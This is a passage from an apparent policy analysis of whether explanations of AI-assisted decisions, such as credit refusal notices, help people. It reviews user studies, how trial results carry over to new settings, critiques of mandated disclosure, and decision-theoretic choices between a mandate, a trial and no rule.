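The Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment gave discouraging results on whether explanations help people spot errors, at least where the algorithm had ignored relevant information. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports a more encouraging result for patients. Participants with no medical training interpreted radiology reports with an AI system's help. When both the participant and the AI had been wrong, an explanation of the AI's wrong prediction moved participants towards the right answer. The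 researchers suggest that explanations led people to reflect on their own judgement.

That is the opposite of what happened to the clinicians in Jabbour's trial. One possible reason is that a lay reader who starts with a wrong answer can improve it by reconsidering, whereas a clinician who starts with a right one can only do worse by following a biased model. The finding could support giving patients explanations alongside their reports. Before writing a rule that relies on patients to catch mistakes, a regulator would also need to know how often explanations lead people away from a correct answer.

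None of the experiments described here asked people to contest a real decision about themselves or followed people who had been advised how to get a different result. It would take months or years to learn whether an applicant who was told to save $14,000 did so, and whether the bank then accepted her. Legislators and researchers often justify counterfactual explanations on the grounds that they help people get a different result, so the lack of evidence is a serious weakness in the case for requiring them.

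Ratings of fairness, trust and satisfaction are easier to collect, but they measure people's opinions. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 psychology students played patients with stomach pain. MediBot, a simulated system, told them they had irritable bowel syndrome and put them on a diet. Weeks later in the story, after the symptoms had got worse, it changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

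The researchers were interested in satisfaction and trust, though this would also have been a good way to test whether an explanation encourages patients to question a wrong diagnosis or seek a second opinion. A patient who is satisfied with an explanation of a wrong diagnosis may wait longer before going back to the doctor, so a higher rating could be a bad sign. The study by Binns and colleagues, in which people rated the fairness of fictional decisions, has the same limitation when used as evidence for a right to contest decisions. Ratings like these could support a rule meant to treat people with respect, provided the regulator states that purpose.

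None of the studies described here followed real applicants after a credit refusal notice to see how many disputed a record, won a review or later obtained a loan. Older research on consumer credit may include studies that did this, but the Financial Conduct Authority's researchers still saw a gap in the evidence in 2025. Refusal notices ought to be the best source of field evidence, because US lenders have sent them for so long.

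One practical obstacle is the number of people a trial would need. Suppose that 5% of refusals are wrong and that, as in the invented example, 2% of the people wrongly refused get a correction. That is one correction per 1,000 refusals. If a better notice doubled this to two per 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 refused applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but a large lender could run the trial by sending the new letter to a randomly chosen half of the people it refuses.

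### When the public wants an explanation

Public opinion is relevant if a legislature decides that people deserve explanations whether or not they use them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question before voting. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. They chose between three imaginary systems in four scenarios.

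| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors mostly cared about getting the right treatment. Some said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That makes sense for a patient who gets the kidney, but one who was passed over might want an explanation, as a refused loan applicant might. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and so that humans could find and correct bias.

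Despite the preference for accuracy in health care, 10 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation in the stroke scenario, and 13 thought so in the kidney scenario. The recruitment result was less stable than it appears from the total, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle option while the Manchester jurors split equally among all three.

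The researchers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match the performance of real systems. Where an explainable model is as accurate as an opaque one, there is no trade-off, and the votes no longer indicate what people would want. None of the scenarios concerned lending. Within those limits, the jurors' votes could support a stronger duty to explain in recruitment than in diagnosis. Such a rule would be based on what people want, because the jurors did not test whether a rejected candidate could use an explanation to do better next time.

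### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Several attempts to count the missing studies suggest that the problem extends well beyond credit. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported tests of their method on humans.

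The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", one of the most common terms for this kind of research. Their count of 128 studies also looks low next to other reviews. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues included 82 studies from health care alone. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, analysed 107 experiments from research on information systems and human-computer interaction. Unless the two collections overlap heavily, together they contain more studies than Suh and colleagues found across all fields.

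Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten user evaluations, only 7% of papers would include one. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found user evaluations in about one in five. The share depends heavily on which papers a researcher counts, but in both cases most papers have no user evaluation.

Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many relied on students, although the intended users were doctors, pilots or security specialists, and some had only two or three experts as participants. Many asked participants only whether the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. A regulator could not base a rule on answers like these, even if every paper included them.

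*Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a 2025 review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found a similar pattern in research on recommendation systems. Researchers were much more likely to test whether a system met their own specifications than whether it worked as intended in the real world. Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* that 88% of the reviewed papers used case studies, 19% surveyed users and 4% evaluated a system in operation.

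CSET cautions that more research is needed to learn whether other fields have the same pattern. A confusing film recommendation does little harm, so researchers may have felt less need to test explanations on viewers than on doctors. But they can usually test a film service on its users within days, whereas a lender's applicants are much harder to reach and take much longer to follow.

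## When a study's result carries over to a regulated setting

Few experiments have tested the people and decisions that explanation laws cover, so regulators usually have to rely on results from other settings. Whether a result also holds in another population and setting depends on how the two settings differ and whether those differences change an explanation's effects. Researchers call this question external validity, or transportability.

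### What has to match

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, organisation and AI system, not about AI in general. The Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment is one of the closest studies to a real refusal notice, but it still differs from one in many ways.

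| | Credit experiment | US refusal notice |
|---|---|---|
| People | UK adults judging invented applicants | Applicants reading about themselves |
| Task | Accept or challenge a decision | Check the reasons, then write to the lender |
| Explanation | One of four formats | Usually up to four principal reasons |
| AI system | Wrong in three of five cases | Probably wrong much less often |
| Incentives | Money for correct answers | The chance of a loan, minus the effort of complaining |
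| Outcome measured | Correct judgements | Wrong refusals reversed |

A difference between the study and the regulated setting matters only if it changes the effect. British and American readers are probably about equally good at noticing that a stated income is wrong, as long as they know the correct figure. It matters much more that the study's participants had that figure in front of them.

Some relevant differences are hard to predict. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an online study of counterfactual explanations, found notable differences between men and women that went beyond differences in education or knowledge of AI. The role of the person reading the explanation may matter too. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) simulated decisions about the participants themselves, and warns that explanations may work differently for people in other roles.

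About a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) used a simulated AI system. Researchers who simulate a system choose its mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real credit model.

Whether an explanation appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts made parole decisions alone, with simulated AI advice, and with advice plus explanations about fairness. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the explanations narrowed racial and gender gaps in accuracy and in how often participants wrongly refused parole. A regulator trying to reduce discrimination would see a substantial benefit that one interested only in accuracy would miss.

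### Working somewhere and working here

In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, Nancy Cartwright (2011) distinguishes the claim that a policy works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. An ideal randomised trial can prove that a policy helped some of the people in the trial, but it does not by itself show that the policy will help anyone elsewhere.

Cartwright's *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’* describes trials in Tennessee which showed that smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, but scores barely improved. The widely accepted account is that the state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. An explanation mandate could fail in a similar way. A bank that volunteers for a trial may have experienced staff to handle disputes, but if every bank needs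 such staff in the same year, many will have to hire people who have never reviewed a credit decision.

Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, uses a simple equation to show why effect sizes seldom carry over. The outcome for person i is

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here x(i) is the treatment, such as receiving an explanation, z(i) covers other causes, and a is a constant. b(i) is how much the treatment contributes for person i. It varies because a treatment usually works only in combination with other conditions, which Cartwright calls support factors. A trial measures the average of b(i) among its participants, so its result depends on what share of them had the support factors, and that share is likely to be different in another setting.

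Cartwright's argument for expecting at least some benefit in a new setting has three premises. Applied to a refusal notice, they are that the notice worked somewhere, that it can work in the same way here, and that at least some people here have the support factors it needs. These factors include an applicant who knows what her record should contain and a reviewer with the authority to change the decision. The conclusion can be no more certain than the weakest premise. A trial supports only the first premise, and regulators seldom collect evidence on the other two.

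Support factors also depend on how a policy is supposed to work. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) discusses a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. The tax could reduce sales because people mind paying more, or because the higher price reminds them of the government's health warnings. The reminder works only on people who recall the warnings and connect the price with the tax. An explanation mandate might work by informing applicants or by making a bank ashamed of its worst reasons for decisions. An experiment on what applicants understand is relevant to the first effect but provides almost no evidence about the second.

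A regulator who waited for proof of every premise this standard requires might never act, but some support factors are easy to check. For example, an employer can report how often its staff learn whether their decisions were right, and a regulator can use that figure to adjust a trial's result.

### Reweighting a result

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such an adjustment is justified. In its simplest form,

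effect in the new setting = Σ (effect in group z × share of z in the new setting)

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose a trial finds that explanations raise accuracy by 6 percentage points for people who get feedback on their decisions and lower it by 4 points for people who do not. If 70% of staff in the new setting get feedback, the expected effect is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = +3 points. If only 20% do, it is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2 points. Explanations raise average accuracy only when more than 40% of staff get feedback. A regulator who knew only the trial's average gain of 3 points would not know that the effect depends on how many staff get feedback.

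Demographers have used this arithmetic, known as standardisation, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim specified when it gives the right answer. Most importantly, the effect within each group must be the same in both settings. The explanation also must not change which group people belong to. The regulator needs to know the size of each group, and the trial must have included people from every group.

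The requirement for equal effects can fail even when the groups have the same name. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict its result in New York, where people are older. If age affects how people respond, the researchers can reweight the results by age. But if they recorded only language skill, which matters only because it is related to age, reweighting by skill could give the wrong answer, because people with the same skill may differ in age between the two cities.

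The term "feedback" could mislead a regulator in the same way. Feedback may help only when it arrives within minutes, as it did for everyone in the trial's feedback group. If so, and 70% of a bank's loan officers get feedback but only 20% get it within minutes, the formula predicts a gain of 3 points when the true effect is a loss of 2 points.

A different problem arises when the explanation changes which group people fall into. A regulator might divide loan officers into those who spend more than five minutes on a file and those who spend less. If explanations make officers slow down, the share of officers in each group measured before the mandate will be wrong once it takes effect, and the simple formula will no longer work.

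Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can be consistent with two situations that require different formulas for applying a result to a new population. Choosing the right formula requires knowing why the populations differ, which statistics alone cannot reveal. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A regulator could instead publish its main assumption, for example that feedback helps loan officers as much as it helped the trial's participants, so that lenders and consumer groups could dispute it.

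Even when the assumptions hold, reweighting doesn't remove the uncertainty in the original estimates. If each group's effect had a margin of error of 3 points, the estimate of −2 would have a margin of about 2.5, so its range would include a small benefit. A regulator also can't yet replace the invented figures with real ones, because the contrast Berger and colleagues found between people with and without feedback comes from different experiments.

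### Whether an explanation adds what the reader lacks

Reweighting requires an existing trial. Without one, a regulator can still estimate the most an explanation could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how every piece of information relates to the right answer and always makes the best choice.

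An explanation is provably worthless to an ideal decision-maker who can already see the details of the case and the AI's output, because software computes the explanation from those same details. An explanation can therefore help a real loan officer only if the officer has not made full use of the file. A refused applicant, however, can't see the file. If the notice mentions a collection account, it gives her new information that she can compare with what she knows.

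Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay a loan. The table shows how often an ideal decision-maker would predict repayment correctly with different information.

| Information available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Only that half of applicants repay | 50% |
| The loan officer's own judgement | 70% |
| The officer's judgement and the explanation | 71% |
| Everything in the file | 80% |

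The file is worth 30 points, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the theoretic value. The officer's judgement already reflects 20 of them, so the remaining 10 are the human-complementary value. The explanation contains only 1 of those 10. The officer could gain the other 9 only if the explanation prompted another look at the file. A trial would measure the behavioural value, which is how much officers actually improve.

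Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the available value, so explanations could still improve them substantially. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

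In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. With one exception for books, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. The measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that their method would have predicted this result before the study began, using only cases with known answers and a pilot in which people decided without explanations.

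But they already knew the results of both experiments, and one finding fits the method less well. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, and the confidence interval (3 to 10) overlaps with the one for genuine highlights (7 to 13). Random highlights can't show why the model reached its answer, but they may have made people read more carefully or accept the AI's answer more often. Someone looking only for useful information in the explanation would probably have missed this gain. If accuracy rose because people accepted the AI's answer more often, the gain would not carry over to a setting with a less accurate system.

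Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, and published their plan before collecting data. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could not interpret them. One model could use all six facts, while another, about equally accurate, used only the four that people understood.

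People's average error with the model that used all six facts fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw the prediction alone and by 5.88 when they also saw an ordinary SHAP explanation. It fell by 6.94 points when the explanation also highlighted facts from which the model had learned something people had missed. With the other model, the same kind of highlighting reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across all conditions. The researchers correctly predicted which model would benefit from the highlighting, but they had deliberately created the gap in people's knowledge. A regulator would have to find such a gap in a real workplace.

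The method is more useful for ruling out a benefit than for predicting one. If the best possible use of all the available information would give 80% accuracy and loan officers already achieve 79%, no explanation can add more than 1 point. A larger gap shows only that there is room to improve, because it measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges this limit in a similar approach. The method also requires knowing the right answers, and a lender does not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

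A regulator can apply the same idea to a notice without any calculation by asking whether a perfect reader in the applicant's position could find the mistake from it. Even that reader could not find the mistaken collection account from the advice to save $14,000 alone, so the regulator does not need a trial to check whether applicants would.

### General rules and local rules

Pi suggested that regulators need findings that either apply broadly or fit their own setting. Rules based on either kind of finding can go wrong. Suppose a law covers two equally large groups of staff, one at banks where 70% get feedback and one at benefits offices where 20% do. With the invented effects, explanations add 3 points at the banks and subtract 2 at the benefits offices. The average gain is half a point, so a general mandate looks mildly beneficial, but it worsens decisions for people applying for benefits.

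Regulators could instead write a separate rule for each sector, based on studies from that sector. This avoids the misleading average, but a sector may have only one small study. Suppose individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and half the participants see explanations. A trial with 400 people has a margin of error of about 2 points, while one with 40 people has a margin of about 6. In the smaller trial, a real gain of 3 points could easily go undetected or appear as a loss.

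Dividing a large study into many groups creates the same problem. If explanations had no effect in any of 20 groups, a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would still expect to find an effect in one of them. In the online loan and hiring experiments, explanations seemed to mislead people who enjoy effortful thinking. The risk of a chance finding is another reason not to write different rules for different kinds of reader based on those experiments.

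Statisticians can combine local and general evidence through partial pooling. Suppose a local trial of 40 people finds a gain of 8 points, the average gain elsewhere is 1 point, and true effects typically vary between settings by about 2 points. The variance between settings is 2² = 4, and the trial's sampling variance is 10, so the local result gets a weight of 4/(4 + 10), or 0.29. The combined estimate is 1 + 0.29 × (8 − 1), or about 3 points. With 400 people, the trial's sampling variance would have been 1, its weight 0.8 and the combined estimate 6.6 points.

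Combining the average from other studies with the small local study is better than choosing between them, provided the new setting resembles the others. A benefits office where staff get little feedback and applicants are in urgent need may not resemble them. In that case, adding the average from short online tasks would make the local result look more reliable without making it more accurate. A regulator could instead write a general rule with an exception for places known to lack an important support factor, but would need to know which factors matter.

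### Mechanisms that may carry over better

Cartwright argues that regulators should respond to this dilemma by trying to generalise causes instead of effect sizes. Some causes have what she calls a capacity or a tendency, meaning that they contribute in much the same way almost everywhere. A magnet tested in a laboratory will attract metal elsewhere. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears blocked airways in almost anyone because it relies on structures nearly every human body shares, so it does not have to be tested again in each town.

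For explanations, the most plausible tendency of this kind is that people notice when a specific statement contradicts something they know. This would help explain why nearly everyone in the credit experiment caught the wrong input data. If the tendency is real, a regulator could reasonably require notices about jobs, housing and benefits to state the figures on record, even without a trial in each sector. No comparable tendency supports the broader claim that explanations improve judgement, because studies have found both positive and negative effects.

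However, a tendency describes only what one cause contributes, and other causes may outweigh it. In California, small classes may still have helped while worse teaching cancelled the benefit. Similarly, an official-looking letter might reveal a wrong figure but also persuade the reader that the bank must be right. Only a study could show which effect is stronger for a particular kind of letter and reader.

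Cartwright also admits that there is no agreed method for establishing a tendency. A handful of trials is not enough, and researchers need a good theory of why the cause should have that power. This is a serious weakness, because it is easy to invent a convincing story about how people read. A regulator can use a well-supported mechanism to decide what a notice should contain, but comparing the benefits with the costs of compliance still requires an estimate of how many decisions the notice would correct.

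### How long a result lasts

Even a trial run in the regulated setting itself can become outdated, because the AI's accuracy can change quickly. Suppose explanations lead staff to correct 20% of the AI errors they would otherwise have accepted, but also to overturn 2% of its correct outputs. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions staff correct 40 of its 200 errors and wrongly overturn 16 of its 800 correct outputs, a net gain of 24 correct decisions. If a new version is right 95% of the time and staff respond to the explanations in the same way, they correct 10 of its 50 errors and wrongly overturn 19 of its 950 correct outputs, a net loss of 9.

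The same reweighting formula applies here, with cases instead of people as the groups. A regulator with reliable estimates of the two effects could update the result whenever the AI's error rate changed, without a new trial. But staff might check less carefully once errors became rare, and then the 20% would fall and the old estimates would no longer apply.

Few studies measure precisely enough how explanations affect accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations left accuracy unchanged at about 34% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from about 65% to 62% when the AI was right. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so the study is not a reliable basis for predicting what would happen with a more accurate system.

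Broad patterns may last longer than estimates for a particular system. The overall results for people working with AI were similar in the 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, even though they share almost no studies and the newer one covers only generative AI. The results for explanations were less stable.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial and stating which people, task, organisation and AI system the findings are meant to cover. A regulator could record the same details alongside the evidence for a rule and review the rule when they no longer match the regulated setting. For example, if a lender replaces its SHAP charts with letters written by a chatbot, even a trial of the charts from the previous year is little help in predicting how applicants will respond to the letters.

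## Choosing a rule when its effects are uncertain

A regulator without good evidence from its own sector can require explanations, decline to require them, or try a requirement on a small scale first. The choice depends partly on whether explanations are worth having even when they do not improve decisions.

### Reasons that do not depend on better decisions

One argument for explanations is that they respect a person's autonomy and dignity. On this view, a bank owes a refused applicant its reasons even if she never uses them. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, illustrate the fear behind this argument with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge.

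Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have inherent value but doubt that this settles much in practice, because that value does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness when they conflict and gives little guidance on what type of explanation to provide. For example, a list of principal reasons and a conversation with a loan officer could both show an applicant respect. The appeal to inherent value does rule out some explanations, because a bank does not respect an applicant by sending her a false reason or one it knows she cannot read.

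They also connect this argument to research on procedural justice by Tom Tyler and others, which found that people may accept an outcome they dislike if they think the process was fair. That is a claim about the effects of explanations, so researchers can test it. Troublingly, a courteous explanation might also persuade a wrongly refused applicant to accept a decision she ought to contest.

Another argument, about power, comes from *The Right to Explanation* by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. It starts from informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need this ability most in hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid. For Vredenburgh, a right to explanation exists only if people's interest in self-advocacy is important and under threat,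 explanations protect that interest better than the alternatives, and the burden is tolerable for everyone.

Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence, but no lawyer in the family, would not have known they had grounds to complain. To complain, they would also have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation because it gives the reasons that are supposed to justify a rule, and US credit law does not require one.

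This argument is more specific about what organisations should explain. Vredenburgh wants them to explain the general rules behind their decisions, and wants the people affected to have free help from experts such as caseworkers. For instance, an Australian welfare system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

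Vredenburgh's argument also depends on evidence, because whether explanations protect people better than the alternatives, and with what drawbacks, is partly a factual question. She acknowledges that an explanation cannot help someone overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process. If a trial found that a particular notice did not help people contest decisions, her argument would support a different notice or more caseworkers.

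Who should receive the explanation is also an open question. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, MINT Lab's summary of a paper by the philosopher Seth Lazar, describes a requirement that the public be able to know about governing power and challenge it. A letter to one applicant does little to meet this requirement, but publishing the general rules might do much more. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one.

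These arguments give organisations a reason to keep people informed, even without proof that explanations improve decisions. But a regulator still has to decide what to require, and a duty that seems respectful may not help anyone.

### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that laws requiring one party to give another standard information usually fail. It identifies several hundred such laws in three US states, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding, and reviews research on whether they work.

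The results were poor even when people had strong reasons to pay attention. In one large study, fewer than half of breast-cancer patients understood survival rates, although they considered the rates important and had consulted many sources. About 90% of consumers misunderstood how a lender's quoted interest rate relates to the annual percentage rate it must disclose. In a study of online contracts, only about one person in 1,000 scrolled through the terms, and those who did typically spent 29 seconds on them.

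Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure is inherently bound to fail, because it works only if lawmakers, organisations and readers complete a long series of unlikely steps. The invented table of 1,000 wrongly refused applicants shows how quickly applicants can drop out over such a series.

They also argue that disclosure can do harm, partly by displacing better regulation. Organisations may also respond badly to it. One study they cite found that public report cards on hospitals and doctors made providers reluctant to treat severely ill patients, whose outcomes got worse. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

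Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reach a similar conclusion about AI. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and think policymakers should consider models that people can interpret directly, even though these are sometimes less accurate.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general critique targets standard, pre-packaged information, so how far it applies to an explanation mandate depends on what the mandate requires. It applies to the public notice that Colorado requires before a decision and to much of California's advance notice. It applies less to a refusal letter that names a collection account, because the letter is short, concerns one person's file, and arrives when that person has a reason to read it.

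The cancer patients also had good reasons to read, so motivation is not enough. But they had to understand probabilities, whereas the loan applicant only has to recognise that a debt is not hers. The critique is therefore more convincing against general descriptions of how a system works than against specific facts that readers can check from memory.

### Replies to the critique

In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book on disclosure, Bubb (2015) agrees that most disclosure rests on an unrealistic picture of how people make decisions. But he thinks a general presumption against disclosure is as mistaken as excessive faith in it, and that researchers should test which disclosures work.

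Bubb points out that some disclosures work by influencing people without teaching them much. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average calories per purchase fell by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts. One study estimated that graphic warnings on cigarette packets reduced smoking in Canada by 12% to 20%.

This approach is hard to copy in a refusal notice because the regulator has to know which way to push people. Almost every smoker would be better off smoking less, but most refused applicants may have no mistake to contest. A letter that strongly encouraged everyone to appeal would help applicants the bank had wrongly refused and waste everyone else's time. Bubb describes a similar difficulty with cigarette warnings that make the risks more vivid. He calculates that 58.5% of smokers already estimate the risk of death correctly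 or overestimate it, so such warnings would tend to make their beliefs less accurate.

In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Eric Orts replies to Ben-Shahar and Schneider that disclosure can also change the organisation that has to provide it. A company that must report its greenhouse gas emissions may review its own practices, whether or not the public reads the report. Orts also objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat long contracts, which companies write mainly to protect themselves, as evidence against disclosures that governments require.

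An explanation mandate might also improve how banks make decisions. But Orts mostly gives examples of disclosures that seem sensible, such as fuel economy figures, and does not measure their effects. The hospital report cards show that organisations can also change for the worse in response to disclosure.

In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful response and then assess what would help. Bubb could accept that advice. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what a regulator should do before anyone has tested a particular disclosure. Decision theory offers several ways to approach that choice.

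### A mandate, a trial or neither

Suppose staff across a sector use AI advice to decide applications. Explaining the advice to them would either produce 3,000 more correct decisions a year or cause 4,000 more wrong ones, and the regulator does not know which. It is planning for the next five years. It can require explanations at every site, require them at none, or run a one-year trial at 20% of sites and then adopt whichever rule did better.

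Over five years, a full mandate adds 5 × 3 = 15 thousand correct decisions if explanations help and loses 5 × 4 = 20 thousand if they harm. The trial covers a fifth of sites in the first year. If explanations help, it adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 thousand correct decisions that year, then 4 × 3 = 12 thousand over the next four years, once the regulator extends the duty to every site. If they harm, it loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 thousand before the regulator drops the idea. These figures assume that the trial's result is always correct and that the trial costs nothing to run.

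| Rule | If explanations help | If explanations harm | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mandate | +15 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| No mandate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| One-year trial, then the better rule | +12.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.4 |

Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out three ways to make such a choice. One of these, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst result. Here that option is to impose no mandate, because both other options could make decisions worse. This is very cautious, since the regulator would give up a possible gain of 12,600 correct decisions to avoid a possible loss of 800.

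Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. In symbols, the regret of choosing option c in state s is

regret(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

Here s is the true state (explanations help or they harm), w is the result, and d ranges over all the options. If explanations help, the full mandate is best, so the regret is 15 − 0 = 15 for no mandate and 15 − 12.6 = 2.4 for the trial. If they harm, no mandate is best, and the regret is 20 for the full mandate and 0.8 for the trial. A regulator using this criterion chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. That is the trial, with a largest regret of 2.4, even though it is not the best option in either state.

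Choosing by expected value requires a probability, p, that explanations help. The full mandate is worth 15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20 on average, and the trial is worth 12.6p − 0.8(1 − p) = 13.4p − 0.8. The full mandate is better than the trial only if p is above about 89%. The trial is better than no mandate if p is above about 6%.

In the earlier calculations from Haag's meta-analysis, p is about 67%, or 85% without the outlying comparisons. The trial is worth more than the full mandate at both values, by 8.1 to 3.3 at 67% and by 10.6 to 9.8 at 85%. But a regulator whose sector differs from Haag's experiments might not trust either probability. Manski recommends considering maximin and minimax regret in this situation, because neither needs a probability.

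Expected value also limits what the regulator should spend on evidence. If p is 50%, the best choice without a trial is no mandate, which is worth 0. Learning the answer immediately would gain the regulator 15 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 7.5 on average. The trial is worth only 5.9, because waiting a year and exposing some sites to a possibly harmful rule reduces the gain by 1.6. It is not worth running if it costs more than 5.9. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of learning without using a probability, by how much it reduces the smallest achievable maximum regret. Here, the trial reduces that regret from 15 to 2.4.

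Manski also considers splitting a population between two policies permanently. Here, a regulator using minimax regret would put 15/(15 + 20), or 43%, of sites under the mandate. The largest regret would then be 8.6. This is lower than under either rule alone, because a wrong choice would affect only some of the sites, but higher than the trial's 2.4, because the regulator never acts on what it learns. Splitting also treats similar applicants differently for five years, which many would consider unfair. The trial does the same, but for only one year.

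A regulator who thinks explanations are also a form of respect can include that in the calculation. Suppose it values the respect shown by five years of explanations everywhere at 5,000 correct decisions, whatever the explanations' other effects. The full mandate is then worth +20 or −15, and it beats the trial if p is above 82%, rather than 89%. If the regulator valued that respect at more than 20,000 decisions, it would prefer the mandate to having none even if explanations made decisions worse. Some defenders of a right to explanation would refuse to trade it against other benefits, though Vredenburgh's condition of tolerable cost allows some weighing of costs.

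None of these criteria proves that a choice is right. Manski describes the resulting choices as reasonable, not optimal, and warns that decision theory covers only possibilities the decision-maker has listed. The example leaves out the possibility that explanations help at some sites and harm at others. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) also finds that two rules can both satisfy the minimax regret criterion but recommend different policies from the same data.

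### When a trial misleads or cannot be reversed

A real trial can give the wrong answer. Its sites may have unusually good staff, or it may measure satisfaction when the regulator cares about correct decisions. The next table shows how the same one-year trial performs when it is less reliable or the regulator cannot withdraw the duty afterwards.

| Trial | If explanations help | If explanations harm | Largest regret | Probability of benefit at which the trial has the highest expected value |
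|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | +12.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 6% to 89% |
| Wrong one time in five | +10.2 | −4.0 | 4.8 | 28% to 77% |
| No better than tossing a coin | +6.6 | −8.8 | 8.8 | None |
| Always leads to a full mandate | +12.6 | −16.8 | 16.8 | None |

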